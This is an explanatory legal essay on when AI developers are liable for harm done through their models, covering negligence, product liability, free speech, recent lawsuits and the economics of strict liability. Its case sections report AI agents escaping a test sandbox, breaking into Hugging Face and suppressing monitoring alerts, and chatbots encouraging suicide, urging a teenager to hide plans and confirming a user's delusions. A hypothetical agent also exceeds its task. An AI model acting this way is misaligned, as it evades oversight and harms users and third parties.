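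Manufacturers must also allow for foreseeable misuse, such as somebody standing on a chair. Courts are usually more reluctant to hold them liable when the misuse is a crime. But in 2023, a federal judge in California allowed cities to pursue claims against Hyundai and Kia for selling cars without engine immobilisers, which made the cars easy to steal.

Courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues reported that software usually did not count as one unless it was part of a physical object. Since then, a Missouri appeals court has treated the Lyft app as a product, and a federal judge in Florida has done the same for a chatbot, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. In 2023, a California state judge declined to treat social media platforms as products, though she let the negligence claims continue.

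Treating models as products would also affect people besides the developer. Anyone who sells or commercially distributes a defective product can be liable for it, so the company behind the coding assistant could be responsible for a flaw in a model it did not train. But courts generally do not hold the maker of a component liable for a defect in someone else's finished product if the component itself was sound.

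### Abnormally dangerous activities

The patient might argue that releasing a model with strong hacking abilities is abnormally dangerous, like blasting, which would make the developer liable even if it had taken reasonable care. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity qualifies only if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Some scholars, including Weil, think the most capable models could meet this test.

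Existing cases are against her. Courts usually apply the rule to people who carry out a dangerous activity, not to those who sell the means. In 1985, Oregon's highest court refused to apply it to the sale of a handgun because the danger came from improper use, not from the sale. Ramakrishnan adds that powerful models will probably become common, which would make the "not in common use" condition harder to meet. He also doubts that judges could draw a sensible line between finding flaws in simple code, finding them in complex code, and carrying out a whole attack. A legislature could draw one, but that would not settle whether strict liability is good policy.

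### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, which is why social networks are not normally liable for their users' posts. The protection does not cover anyone even partly responsible for creating the information, as a developer may be when its model writes an exploit for a criminal. The developer could argue that the model only rearranges text from its training data at the user's request. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute might not protect this kind of AI output, although the Court did not decide the case on that question. A website that hosts models trained by others has a stronger claim to protection, at least if it had no part in making them.

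The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is a more serious obstacle to some claims. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them, partly because liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. If a model's explanations are like a book's, its developer could make the same argument.

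The protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. An AI company would not make that concession, so the decision helps the patient less than it first appears to.

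Her better argument is that an exploit does something when it runs. Federal judges accepted a similar point in 2001, in a case about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. They agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order against publishing the program because of what it did. On that reasoning, a lesson on network security would have more protection than working attack software. Courts may also find that a model's output isn't the company's speech at all. At an early stage of the Florida chatbot case, the judge was not prepared to hold that the output was speech.

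### Hosted models, open weights and theft

The patient's case so far involves a model that runs on a company's servers. Her legal position changes if the criminal downloaded the model or used a stolen copy.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Covers release, safeguards and monitoring | Covers the decision to release, but it is harder to prove which model was used | Covers careless storage |
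| Product liability | Possible, if the model counts as a product | Doubtful if the release had no commercial purpose | Very unlikely, since the company did not sell or distribute the model |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely, though the company could not rely on the cases about sellers |
| Duty to protect or warn | Possible, if the company learns of a threat | Rarely relevant, since the developer does not see the use | Possibly a duty to report the theft |

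With open weights, the developer's whole case may depend on its decision to release them. A jury would consider what the developer knew about the model's abilities, how easily users could strip out the refusals, and how much the release helped researchers and defenders. The patient would have more trouble showing which model the criminal used, because the company would have no records of his requests. Ramakrishnan notes the unfortunate result that the riskier form of release can expose the company to less liability. Negligence law partly offsets this, since a jury may decide that releasing the weights was itself careless.

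The nearest precedent for stolen model weights is a 2008 ruling by Florida's highest court. A man in Florida had died in 2001 from anthrax sent through the post, and his family claimed that it came from a government laboratory. The court held that a laboratory holding such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A developer whose model could cause deaths on a similar scale would probably owe a similar duty. If the model is mainly good at writing essays, a judge would be more likely to hold the thief alone responsible.

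### What the user faces

The criminal's own liability is much clearer. He broke into the hospital's network on purpose, so the patient and the hospital can sue him without arguing about foreseeability or intervening acts, and a jury can add punitive damages. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets hacking victims sue if they meet certain conditions, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

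The same act makes it a crime to damage computers without authorisation or to threaten such damage for money. Intentional damage can bring up to 10 years in prison for a first offence, up to 20 if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury, and up to life if he knowingly or recklessly causes death. Using an AI model is no defence, and an offender who set a model to work on extortion would still be liable if the model chose the target.

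An honest user can be liable too. A security tester with permission to attack one company might give a model a vague instruction and leave it running overnight, and the model might break into a hospital by mistake. She would probably lack the intent required for the criminal offences, but a patient harmed by the break-in could sue her for negligence. The jury would consider whether a careful tester would have limited the model's network access and monitored what it was doing. The jury would probably also ask the developer why the model went beyond the job it had been given.

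## What have courts been asked to decide about AI harms?

The hospital case is invented, but AI companies already face real lawsuits over suicides, stalking, shootings and hacking. Most of these cases have produced only allegations so far. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which gives the plaintiff's account of what happened. If the company asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether the law could provide a remedy. The two sides test each other's evidence later. A settlement ends the case without deciding who was right.

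The table gives the furthest step reported for each of the main cases by December 2026.

| Case | Who was hurt | Furthest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A 14-year-old user | Judge let most claims proceed, May 2025; settlement, January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | A 16-year-old user | OpenAI's answer, November 2025 |
| Coordinated California cases (JCCP 5431) | Users, some of them teenagers | New complaints, October 2026 |
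| Doe v. OpenAI | A woman stalked by a user | Complaint, April 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Users, and victims of a university shooting | Complaint, June 2026 |
| British Columbia's suit against OpenAI | Victims of a school shooting | Suit under way |
| Eight state suits against OpenAI | Users, especially children | Complaints, October 2026 |
| California v. OpenAI | Hugging Face and, the state says, the public | Complaint, November 2026 |

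### Harm to users

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Garcia says he became withdrawn and dependent on the app, and that some of the characters had sexual conversations with him. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after one of the characters urged him to "come home" to it. His therapist did not know he used the app. Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, among other things.

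In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants argued that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment, that the app was a service and not a product, and that they owed the plaintiff's son no duty of care. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let every claim but one go ahead. Judge Anne Conway dismissed the mother's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at her son and she was not present.

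Lawyers have described the scope of Judge Conway's product ruling differently. The headline of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* suggests a general rule, while Winston & Strawn describes a narrower one, which the order supports. She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". So Garcia could complain that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms. The sexual conversations themselves were not a product, though the judge accepted that the design defects had made them possible. The ruling also concerned a finished app, not the general-purpose model behind it.

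Her decision on speech was just as limited. She agreed that Character could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech. She was not prepared to hold that they do "at this stage", so the companies could try again with better arguments.

On whether the companies owed a duty of care, Garcia conceded that they never had physical custody or control of her son. She argued that Character's control over the app, which she said was aimed at children, was enough to create a special relationship, but Judge Conway found that she had cited no authority for this. The judge instead accepted that the companies had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. This reasoning could also help third parties, because it does not require a special relationship with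 the person harmed.

The claims against Google matter most for companies that supply models to others. Character's founders had worked on Google's chatbot technology before starting the company. Judge Conway said that Google would not be a component supplier merely because Character had used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the app and provided the specialised computing it needed, and this was enough for the claim to proceed. The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped Character distribute a dangerous product, since Google's own researchers had studied the dangers of such chatbots. She contrasted this with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack, since they had given the terrorists the same service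 as everybody else.

On this reasoning, the hospital's patient would find it easier to sue a developer that had helped build the coding assistant than one that had only sold ordinary access to its model. A claim that either company had knowingly helped the criminal would probably fail for the same reason a similar claim failed against Twitter, unless the company had discovered what he was doing.

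Garcia's lawsuit ended without a decision on whether she could prove her case. In January 2026, Google and Character agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties had 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court papers did not disclose any terms. No appeal court reviewed Judge Conway's order, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

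Raine v. OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. His parents sued that August in San Francisco for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his plans from them and that OpenAI rushed the model to market. OpenAI denied causing his death, which it attributed at least partly to his misuse of the product. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

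*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026, after a dozen earlier ones. Many of the earlier suits are now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, a California procedure that puts similar cases from different courts before one judge. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (IT-Online, 2026) describes three of the new suits. In one, the family of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, says that ChatGPT steered him unprompted into conversations that convinced him death was freedom. In the other two, adults say that months of use brought on psychosis. The plaintiffs allege negligence and product liability, and some also allege deliberate encouragement of suicide.

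OpenAI's defence in the Raine case is a version of the knife argument, that the person who misuses a tool is responsible for the result. The argument is weaker here than in the hospital case. A criminal looks for ways round each safeguard because he wants to cause harm, whereas a distressed teenager is more like Wentworth's tired pilot. The company can predict that some users will be vulnerable, and a better design may protect many of them. A ruling for these families would therefore show that a developer must allow for vulnerable users, but not that it must pay for the harm a determined criminal does to a stranger.

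### Harm to other people through a user

Doe v. OpenAI is closer to the hospital case because the plaintiff never chose to use the product that she says harmed her. *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes much of the complaint. The plaintiff, an unnamed woman, says that her former boyfriend spent months talking to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and became convinced that he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. She says he used the model to write reports in the style of a psychologist that portrayed her as dangerous and defective, that he sent them to her family, colleagues and clients, and that death threats followed.

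Most of her case is about what OpenAI knew. She says that in August 2025 the company's automated system flagged the man for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" and closed his account. The next day an employee reviewed and restored the account, although it contained the names of people he was targeting and a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". In November she reported him to OpenAI. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then, she says, did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. She sued in April, when he was about to be released, and asked for damages and for orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT handles delusions and psychological reports about real people.

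Her main claim is negligent entrustment, which applies to someone who hands a dangerous thing to a person they should know is likely to misuse it, such as a car owner who lends it to a drunk friend. The knife argument is compatible with this claim, because a kitchen shop that sells a knife to a man who has just said he plans to kill someone also deserves blame. Even the American statute that protects gun sellers from most lawsuits lets victims bring claims of this kind. If a court rejected Doe's claim on the facts she alleges, AI companies would have more protection than gun sellers do.

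Her account also weakens the argument that the man's own choice broke the link between OpenAI's conduct and her injury. Hart and Honoré's rule applies only when the first party did not supply the reasons for the later act. Doe alleges that GPT-4o supplied some of them by confirming his delusions and telling him he was sane, which a knife cannot do. Still, his beliefs may have been just as strong without the model, and thousands of honest customers need reviewers to restore wrongly closed accounts. The jury would have to know what the reviewer saw and how often the same alarm was false.

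On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a much broader lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state circuit court. In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing its dangers, and that the product has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and collected children's data without parental oversight. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state's examples include the death of Adam Raine and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a deadly shooting at Florida State University in 2025. ChatGPT's role in the shooting is also under separate criminal investigation, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

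The ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance, misrepresentation and breach of Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state wants damages, an injunction (a court order to stop certain conduct) and penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation. Florida also wants Altman to pay personally, alleging that he directed the product's design and release.

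Florida's deception claim largely avoids the question of who caused the shooting. To win it, Florida has to show that OpenAI misled people about the product, but not that the gunman would have held back if ChatGPT had refused to help him. Its negligence claim over the shooting is much harder because it does require proof of that.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI over the February 2026 school shooting by a user whose account the company had suspended months earlier. The central allegation is that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

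This case goes beyond the knife argument. A shop assistant who refuses to sell the knife has done what most people would ask, and OpenAI did something similar by suspending the account. The province is in effect arguing that OpenAI should also have called the police. If a court agrees, AI companies would have a duty to report that few sellers have. It would resemble the duty that many American states place on psychotherapists, though a Canadian court would apply its own law.

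### Harm with no malicious user

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Groups of AI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

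On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that it tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards or supervision, and that it misled the public about how safe its testing was. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. He also cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, which would mean they could weaken one of the layers meant to contain them.

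Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK explains that the figure comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times. Nobody has confirmed that each of these was a cyberattack. Some were serious, since the state says that OpenAI's models read non-public data from Australian government websites in June, but others could have been much less harmful. The true number might be higher than 80, because Bonta accuses the company of withholding information about other incidents. The count also depends on how hard a company looks, so a rival that reported fewer incidents would not necessarily be safer.

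OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His first point may help show that the company was no more careless than its competitors, but courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios even though most owners did the same.

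One of California's two claims is public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with something the whole community shares. Traditional examples are blocking a highway and polluting a river. Public officials usually bring the claim, usually to get a court order ending the conduct, and they do not have to show how each member of the public was injured. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

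Governments have stretched public nuisance claims to cover harmful products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a judgment against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. It held that public nuisance did not extend to making, marketing and selling lawful products, partly because a seller does not control a product after the sale. OpenAI can't easily argue that it lacked control in the Hugging Face attack, because it never sold the models involved and was running them in its own tests. It may argue instead that an attack on one private company, now over, did not interfere with a public right.

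The other claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state wants an injunction, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents as violations by each of two companies, the penalties would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Penalties for misleading statements can be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, after the trial judge had counted individual communications as violations. None of this money would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to sue separately to recover its losses.

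Supporters of the knife argument have little reason to object to California's suit. There was no malicious customer to blame, and OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user. Even people who reject all liability for misuse generally accept that a company is liable for its own faults, as a chemical plant's operator is liable for its leaks. The knife comparison may even make them more willing to accept liability, since a knife does not normally injure anyone unless a person is using it.

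But the incident could still matter in cases about malicious users. After July 2026, OpenAI or any of its competitors would have a hard time convincing a court that it never expected its models to break into a real company.

### The eight state suits

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The states coordinated their suits and share the same lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms include encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of designing models to flatter users and keep them talking.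 They raise the Hugging Face attack too, and Iowa has added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. With Florida's suit, courts in nine states may now consider much the same allegations under different state laws. They could easily disagree, as state courts did about gun makers. A company that loses in one state may then find it simplest to change its product everywhere.

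These states, like Florida, are suing partly over what OpenAI told the public. Deception is often easier to prove than causation, but only companies that made misleading claims can be liable for it. A developer that described its model's dangers frankly and released it anyway would have a good defence to a deception claim, even though a criminal could misuse that model just as easily.

### Design and content

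The lawyers suing AI companies have borrowed a good deal from cases about social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, the owner of Instagram, liable for harm to a young user and awarded millions of dollars. A New Mexico jury returned a verdict against Meta within hours, awarding $375 million in damages. In August a judge there added more than $500 million and ordered changes to Meta's products. Meta is appealing both cases, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026).

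Meta and YouTube asked the Los Angeles judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. They argued that the First Amendment and Section 230's protection for users' posts both barred the case. On 9 June the judge refused. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". The judge had also repeatedly told jurors not to base liability on anything that Section 230 protected. The judge said that earlier First Amendment decisions protecting a platform's choices about which posts to show had not dealt with harm from the design itself. Meta expects the appeal court to overturn the ruling.

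Judge Conway drew the same distinction a year earlier, and Mondaq's analysis predicts that AI plaintiffs will rely on it. It also predicts that Section 230 will matter less in AI cases, because a chatbot generates its own text instead of only displaying what other users wrote. Companies would then rely more on the First Amendment, and courts would have to decide whether a chatbot's text is speech.

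The distinction between design and content is harder to apply to a chatbot than to Instagram. Endless scrolling is plainly a design feature and a post is plainly content, so a jury can consider one and ignore the other. Training a model to refuse certain requests is also product design, but the resulting refusals and answers are words. If the coding assistant wrote an exploit for the criminal, the patient would argue that its design was defective because it did not verify his claim to maintain the software and ignored his suspicious pattern of requests. The developer would reply that she was really complaining about a piece of text. Judge Conway's order supports the patient's argument, since it treated missing age checks as a design defect even though the harm came through conversations. But the developer could respond that an age check easily keeps out a whole class of users, whereas no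 simple check identifies a criminal with a plausible story.

### What no court has reached

So far, judges have let claims against a chatbot company proceed and have allowed a jury to hold social media companies liable for their design. Neither ruling establishes that an AI developer is liable for what a user deliberately does to someone else. Doe, Florida and British Columbia have raised that question in cases involving stalking and shooting, where the attackers needed no technical help to do harm.

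No court appears to have decided whether a developer must pay for a large cyber or biological attack by a user. None of the lawsuits above raises that question directly, since no user planned the attack on Hugging Face, and they would settle only parts of it. The chat records in Doe and the British Columbia case show who was using the model, but an attacker could spread his work over several accounts or run an open-weight model that leaves no such records. Doe's lawyers can point to a warning about a named man, but the hospital's patient may find that nobody warned the company. She would also have to answer the argument that the criminal could have got the same exploit elsewhere. That defence is less obvious for a company accused of feeding one man's delusions for months.

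A flaw in software used by many hospitals could also lead to thousands of claims from a single night's attack, and judges sometimes limit a defendant's duty because they fear unlimited liability. A state could sue for public nuisance on the public's behalf, as California has, but such a claim mainly leads to orders to stop the conduct and money to repair the damage to the public. It usually does not compensate individual patients for their injuries.

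Settlements may keep these questions open for a long time. A company has good reason to settle when the facts are terrible, because a loss on appeal would bind it in later cases. Garcia's lawsuit lasted about fifteen months and left one preliminary order that no other court has to follow.

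## How do liability rules change what developers and users do?

Liability can prevent injuries as well as compensate for them, because companies want to avoid paying. How well it prevents them depends partly on whether a company pays only when it was careless, as under negligence, or even when it was careful, as under strict liability.

### The Hand formula

The American judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours, and Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Under his test, skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident without it (P) times the size of the loss (L).

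Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the cost of a precaution should be compared with the average loss it prevents. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year on better safeguards that would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 4% to 1%. The average yearly loss would fall from $4 million to $1 million, a saving of $3 million, so a careful developer would pay for them. If the safeguards cost $4 million a year, the developer could leave them out without being negligent, although a victim would suffer just as much.

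Hand had reasoned similarly in *The T.J. Hooper*, the 1932 case about tugboats without radios. The decision rested on comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

Juries seldom do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted, and doesn't mention costs or probabilities. For most kinds of AI misuse, P would be little more than a guess. The formula is still useful for working out what a rule encourages a company to do.

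### Care and activity

The economist Steven Shavell distinguishes how carefully people do a risky thing (the level of care) from how much of it they do (the level of activity). A driver can take more care by slowing down and reduce the activity by driving less.

Negligence cases are mostly about how carefully someone acted. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but normally not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Ramakrishnan's example is a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Hardly any judge would let a jury call that negligent. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for any accident on the way, so he would take the longer route only if the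 view was worth the extra risk.

An AI developer's activity includes releasing a model at all, the number of customers it accepts and the abilities it gives them.

### The hospital case in numbers

To apply the invented figures above to the hospital case, suppose the $100 million is what an attack would cost the hospital, and the developer earns $0.8 million a year in profit after paying for the safeguards. For now, suppose also that the developer can afford any damages and that courts make no mistakes.

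With no liability, the developer skips the safeguards and earns $2.8 million, while the hospital bears an average loss of $4 million a year. Under strict liability, the safeguards are worth buying because they cost the developer $2 million and reduce its expected damages by $3 million. Under negligence, they save it the full $4 million it could otherwise expect to pay, because a developer that has the safeguards owes nothing.

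The remaining 1% risk costs $1 million a year on average, which the hospital bears under negligence and the developer bears under strict liability. The developer's profit is only $0.8 million a year, so under strict liability it would lose $0.2 million a year by selling the model, and it therefore withdraws the model.

Whether that is a good outcome depends on what other people gain from the model. For example, programmers may use it to repair their code, which gives their customers safer software. The table shows the total yearly gain, which is the developer's profit plus other people's gains, minus the hospital's average loss.

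| Rule | What the developer does | Total if others gain $5 million | Total if others gain nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Releases without the safeguards | $3.8 million | -$1.2 million |
| Negligence | Releases with the safeguards | $4.8 million | -$0.2 million |
| Strict liability | Withdraws the model | $0 | $0 |

If others gain $5 million, strict liability causes a costly mistake by leading the developer to withdraw. If they gain nothing, withdrawal is right, and a negligence rule leads to a $0.2 million loss. Under either rule, the developer makes the same choice whether or not others gain, because it never receives the $5 million.

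Negligence is the better rule with these figures, but it would not be with some others. If an attack cost $1 billion, the remaining 1% risk would cost an average of $10 million a year, and a model that brings everyone a total of $5.8 million should not be on sale. Strict liability would take it off the market, but negligence would do so only if a jury were willing to treat the release itself as careless.

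### The hospital's own precautions

Hand's barge case was about a victim's own carelessness, and a hospital can be careless too. Suppose a $0.4 million security patch would cut the hospital's remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%. The patch would prevent an average loss of $0.5 million, so it is worth installing.

Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so the hospital would bear the cost of an attack and has good reason to install the patch. Under strict liability with full compensation, the developer pays for every attack, so the patch would cost the hospital $0.4 million and save it nothing. A real hospital would still want to protect its patients and reputation, but it would no longer have a financial reason to install the patch.

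A rule on the victim's own fault solves this problem. If a hospital loses its claim by skipping a reasonable precaution, going without the patch exposes it to an average loss of $1 million, so it does better to pay $0.4 million for the patch. In most states, juries instead divide the damages according to fault, so the hospital would install the patch only if it expected to bear more than 40% of the loss for leaving it out.

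Once the hospital has installed the patch, the developer's expected damages fall to $0.5 million, which is less than its profit, so it keeps the model on the market. Strict liability with a rule on the victim's fault therefore avoids the costly mistake in the table, at least with these numbers.

It still does not make the developer account for every cost, because the hospital pays for the patch. If others gained nothing from the model, its total value would be -$0.1 million, yet the developer would earn $0.3 million after damages and go on selling it. Shavell showed in 1980 that no rule for dividing the loss between the two sides can make both of them choose the right level of care and the right level of activity.

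### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. A tiger's owner must pay if it injures a neighbour, however good the fence was, and Weil wants the same rule for AI developers.

Weil's main argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is that developers earn money from their models while strangers bear much of the danger. Users injured by a model can switch to a competitor, but an injured hospital patient who was never a customer cannot. Strict liability makes the developer count the patient's injury as one of its own costs. It also does not require politicians to agree beforehand about how dangerous AI is, because a developer pays only if its model causes harm.

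Weil also argues that strict liability gives developers more reason to look for better precautions. Courts normally compare a defendant with established practice, so under negligence a developer has little reason to invent a safeguard that nobody expects of it. Suppose a developer could invent a new filter for $0.2 million a year that cuts the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%. It would gain nothing from the filter under negligence, but under strict liability the filter saves it $0.5 million in damages and leaves it with a profit of $0.1 million, so it invents the filter and stays in business. If others gain $5 million, the total is $5.1 million a year, which is $0.3 million more than under negligence.

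This is the best argument for strict liability in AI, where developers are still working out which safeguards are effective. The argument holds only if a cheap improvement is available. If the new filter cost $0.4 million, the developer would lose money with or without it and would withdraw the model.

Weil proposes adding punitive damages that make a company pay for risking a catastrophe too large for any company to cover, even if the catastrophe never happens. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and secretly tricks people into taking part. A hundred people suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary compensation is $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

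The award in this example is still too small to make the company take the whole risk into account, because the company pays the $2 billion only if the trial goes visibly wrong. If the chance of that was one in ten, the expected payment when it decided to use the system was $200 million, and the award would need to be ten times as large to deter the company fully.

A jury would also find the probabilities hard to estimate. Suppose the attack on the hospital showed that releasing the model carried a yearly one in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That adds an average cost of $10 million, so the developer should withdraw the model even if others gain $5 million from it. If the chance is one in a million, the added cost is $1 million, and the model should stay available. A tenfold error is easy to make with risks this small, and here it would reverse the decision. Weil accepts that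 such estimates are difficult, but replies that any policy on catastrophic risk relies on them, and that a jury can learn from a failure that has already happened, whereas a regulator usually has to decide before anything has gone wrong.

American courts would have to change their rules to do this. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they hesitate to approve awards many times larger than the compensation, while the award in Weil's example is 200 times larger. Weil also concedes that the threat of these awards might lead companies to eliminate the small, visible failures while doing little about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow such awards only where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one.

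### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's objection centres on the column of the table in which others gain $5 million. Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm from its model, but the developer does not receive all the benefits. This matters most for general-purpose models, because a tool with thousands of uses is likely to help many people who never pay its maker. His imagined coding teacher taught a beginner to hack, but most of its users learn to write useful software, and the developer earns only their subscriptions. He makes the same point about a model that sends e-mails very efficiently, which would also help someone spread malicious software.

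Ramakrishnan uses vaccines as a precedent. He thinks liability probably drove some beneficial vaccines off the market or reduced their supply. He cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that vaccine research flourished and companies introduced new vaccines after Congress shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits.

Weil and Shavell reply that if a model benefits outsiders, the government can subsidise it and still make the developer pay for the harm. In the example, a subsidy of a little over $0.2 million a year would keep the model on the market. Weil adds that letting developers leave some of their costs to victims would be a poorly targeted way to add to the billions of dollars the US already spends on AI subsidies.

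Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how the model behaves. Suppose one kind of request, such as asking how an old flaw worked, brings the developer $0.1 million a year and other people $2 million, and adds $0.3 million to the expected damage from misuse. A strictly liable developer loses $0.2 million by allowing these requests, so it blocks them. A subsidy for releasing the model doesn't change this, because the developer receives it whether or not it blocks the requests. The government would have to pay separately for each useful kind of answer, which hardly seems practical. Under negligence, the developer can allow the requests if a jury would consider that reasonable.

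This argument is convincing for ordinary knowledge and code. It is weaker for abilities that would help only a few legitimate users and could do enormous damage, because the benefits to outsiders may be small compared with the risk.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about what a jury can call negligent. Weil expects courts to check whether a company used established safety methods, not whether it should have built the model. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be careless. He quotes the British judge Lord Reid, who said in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot avoid a substantial risk to others. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

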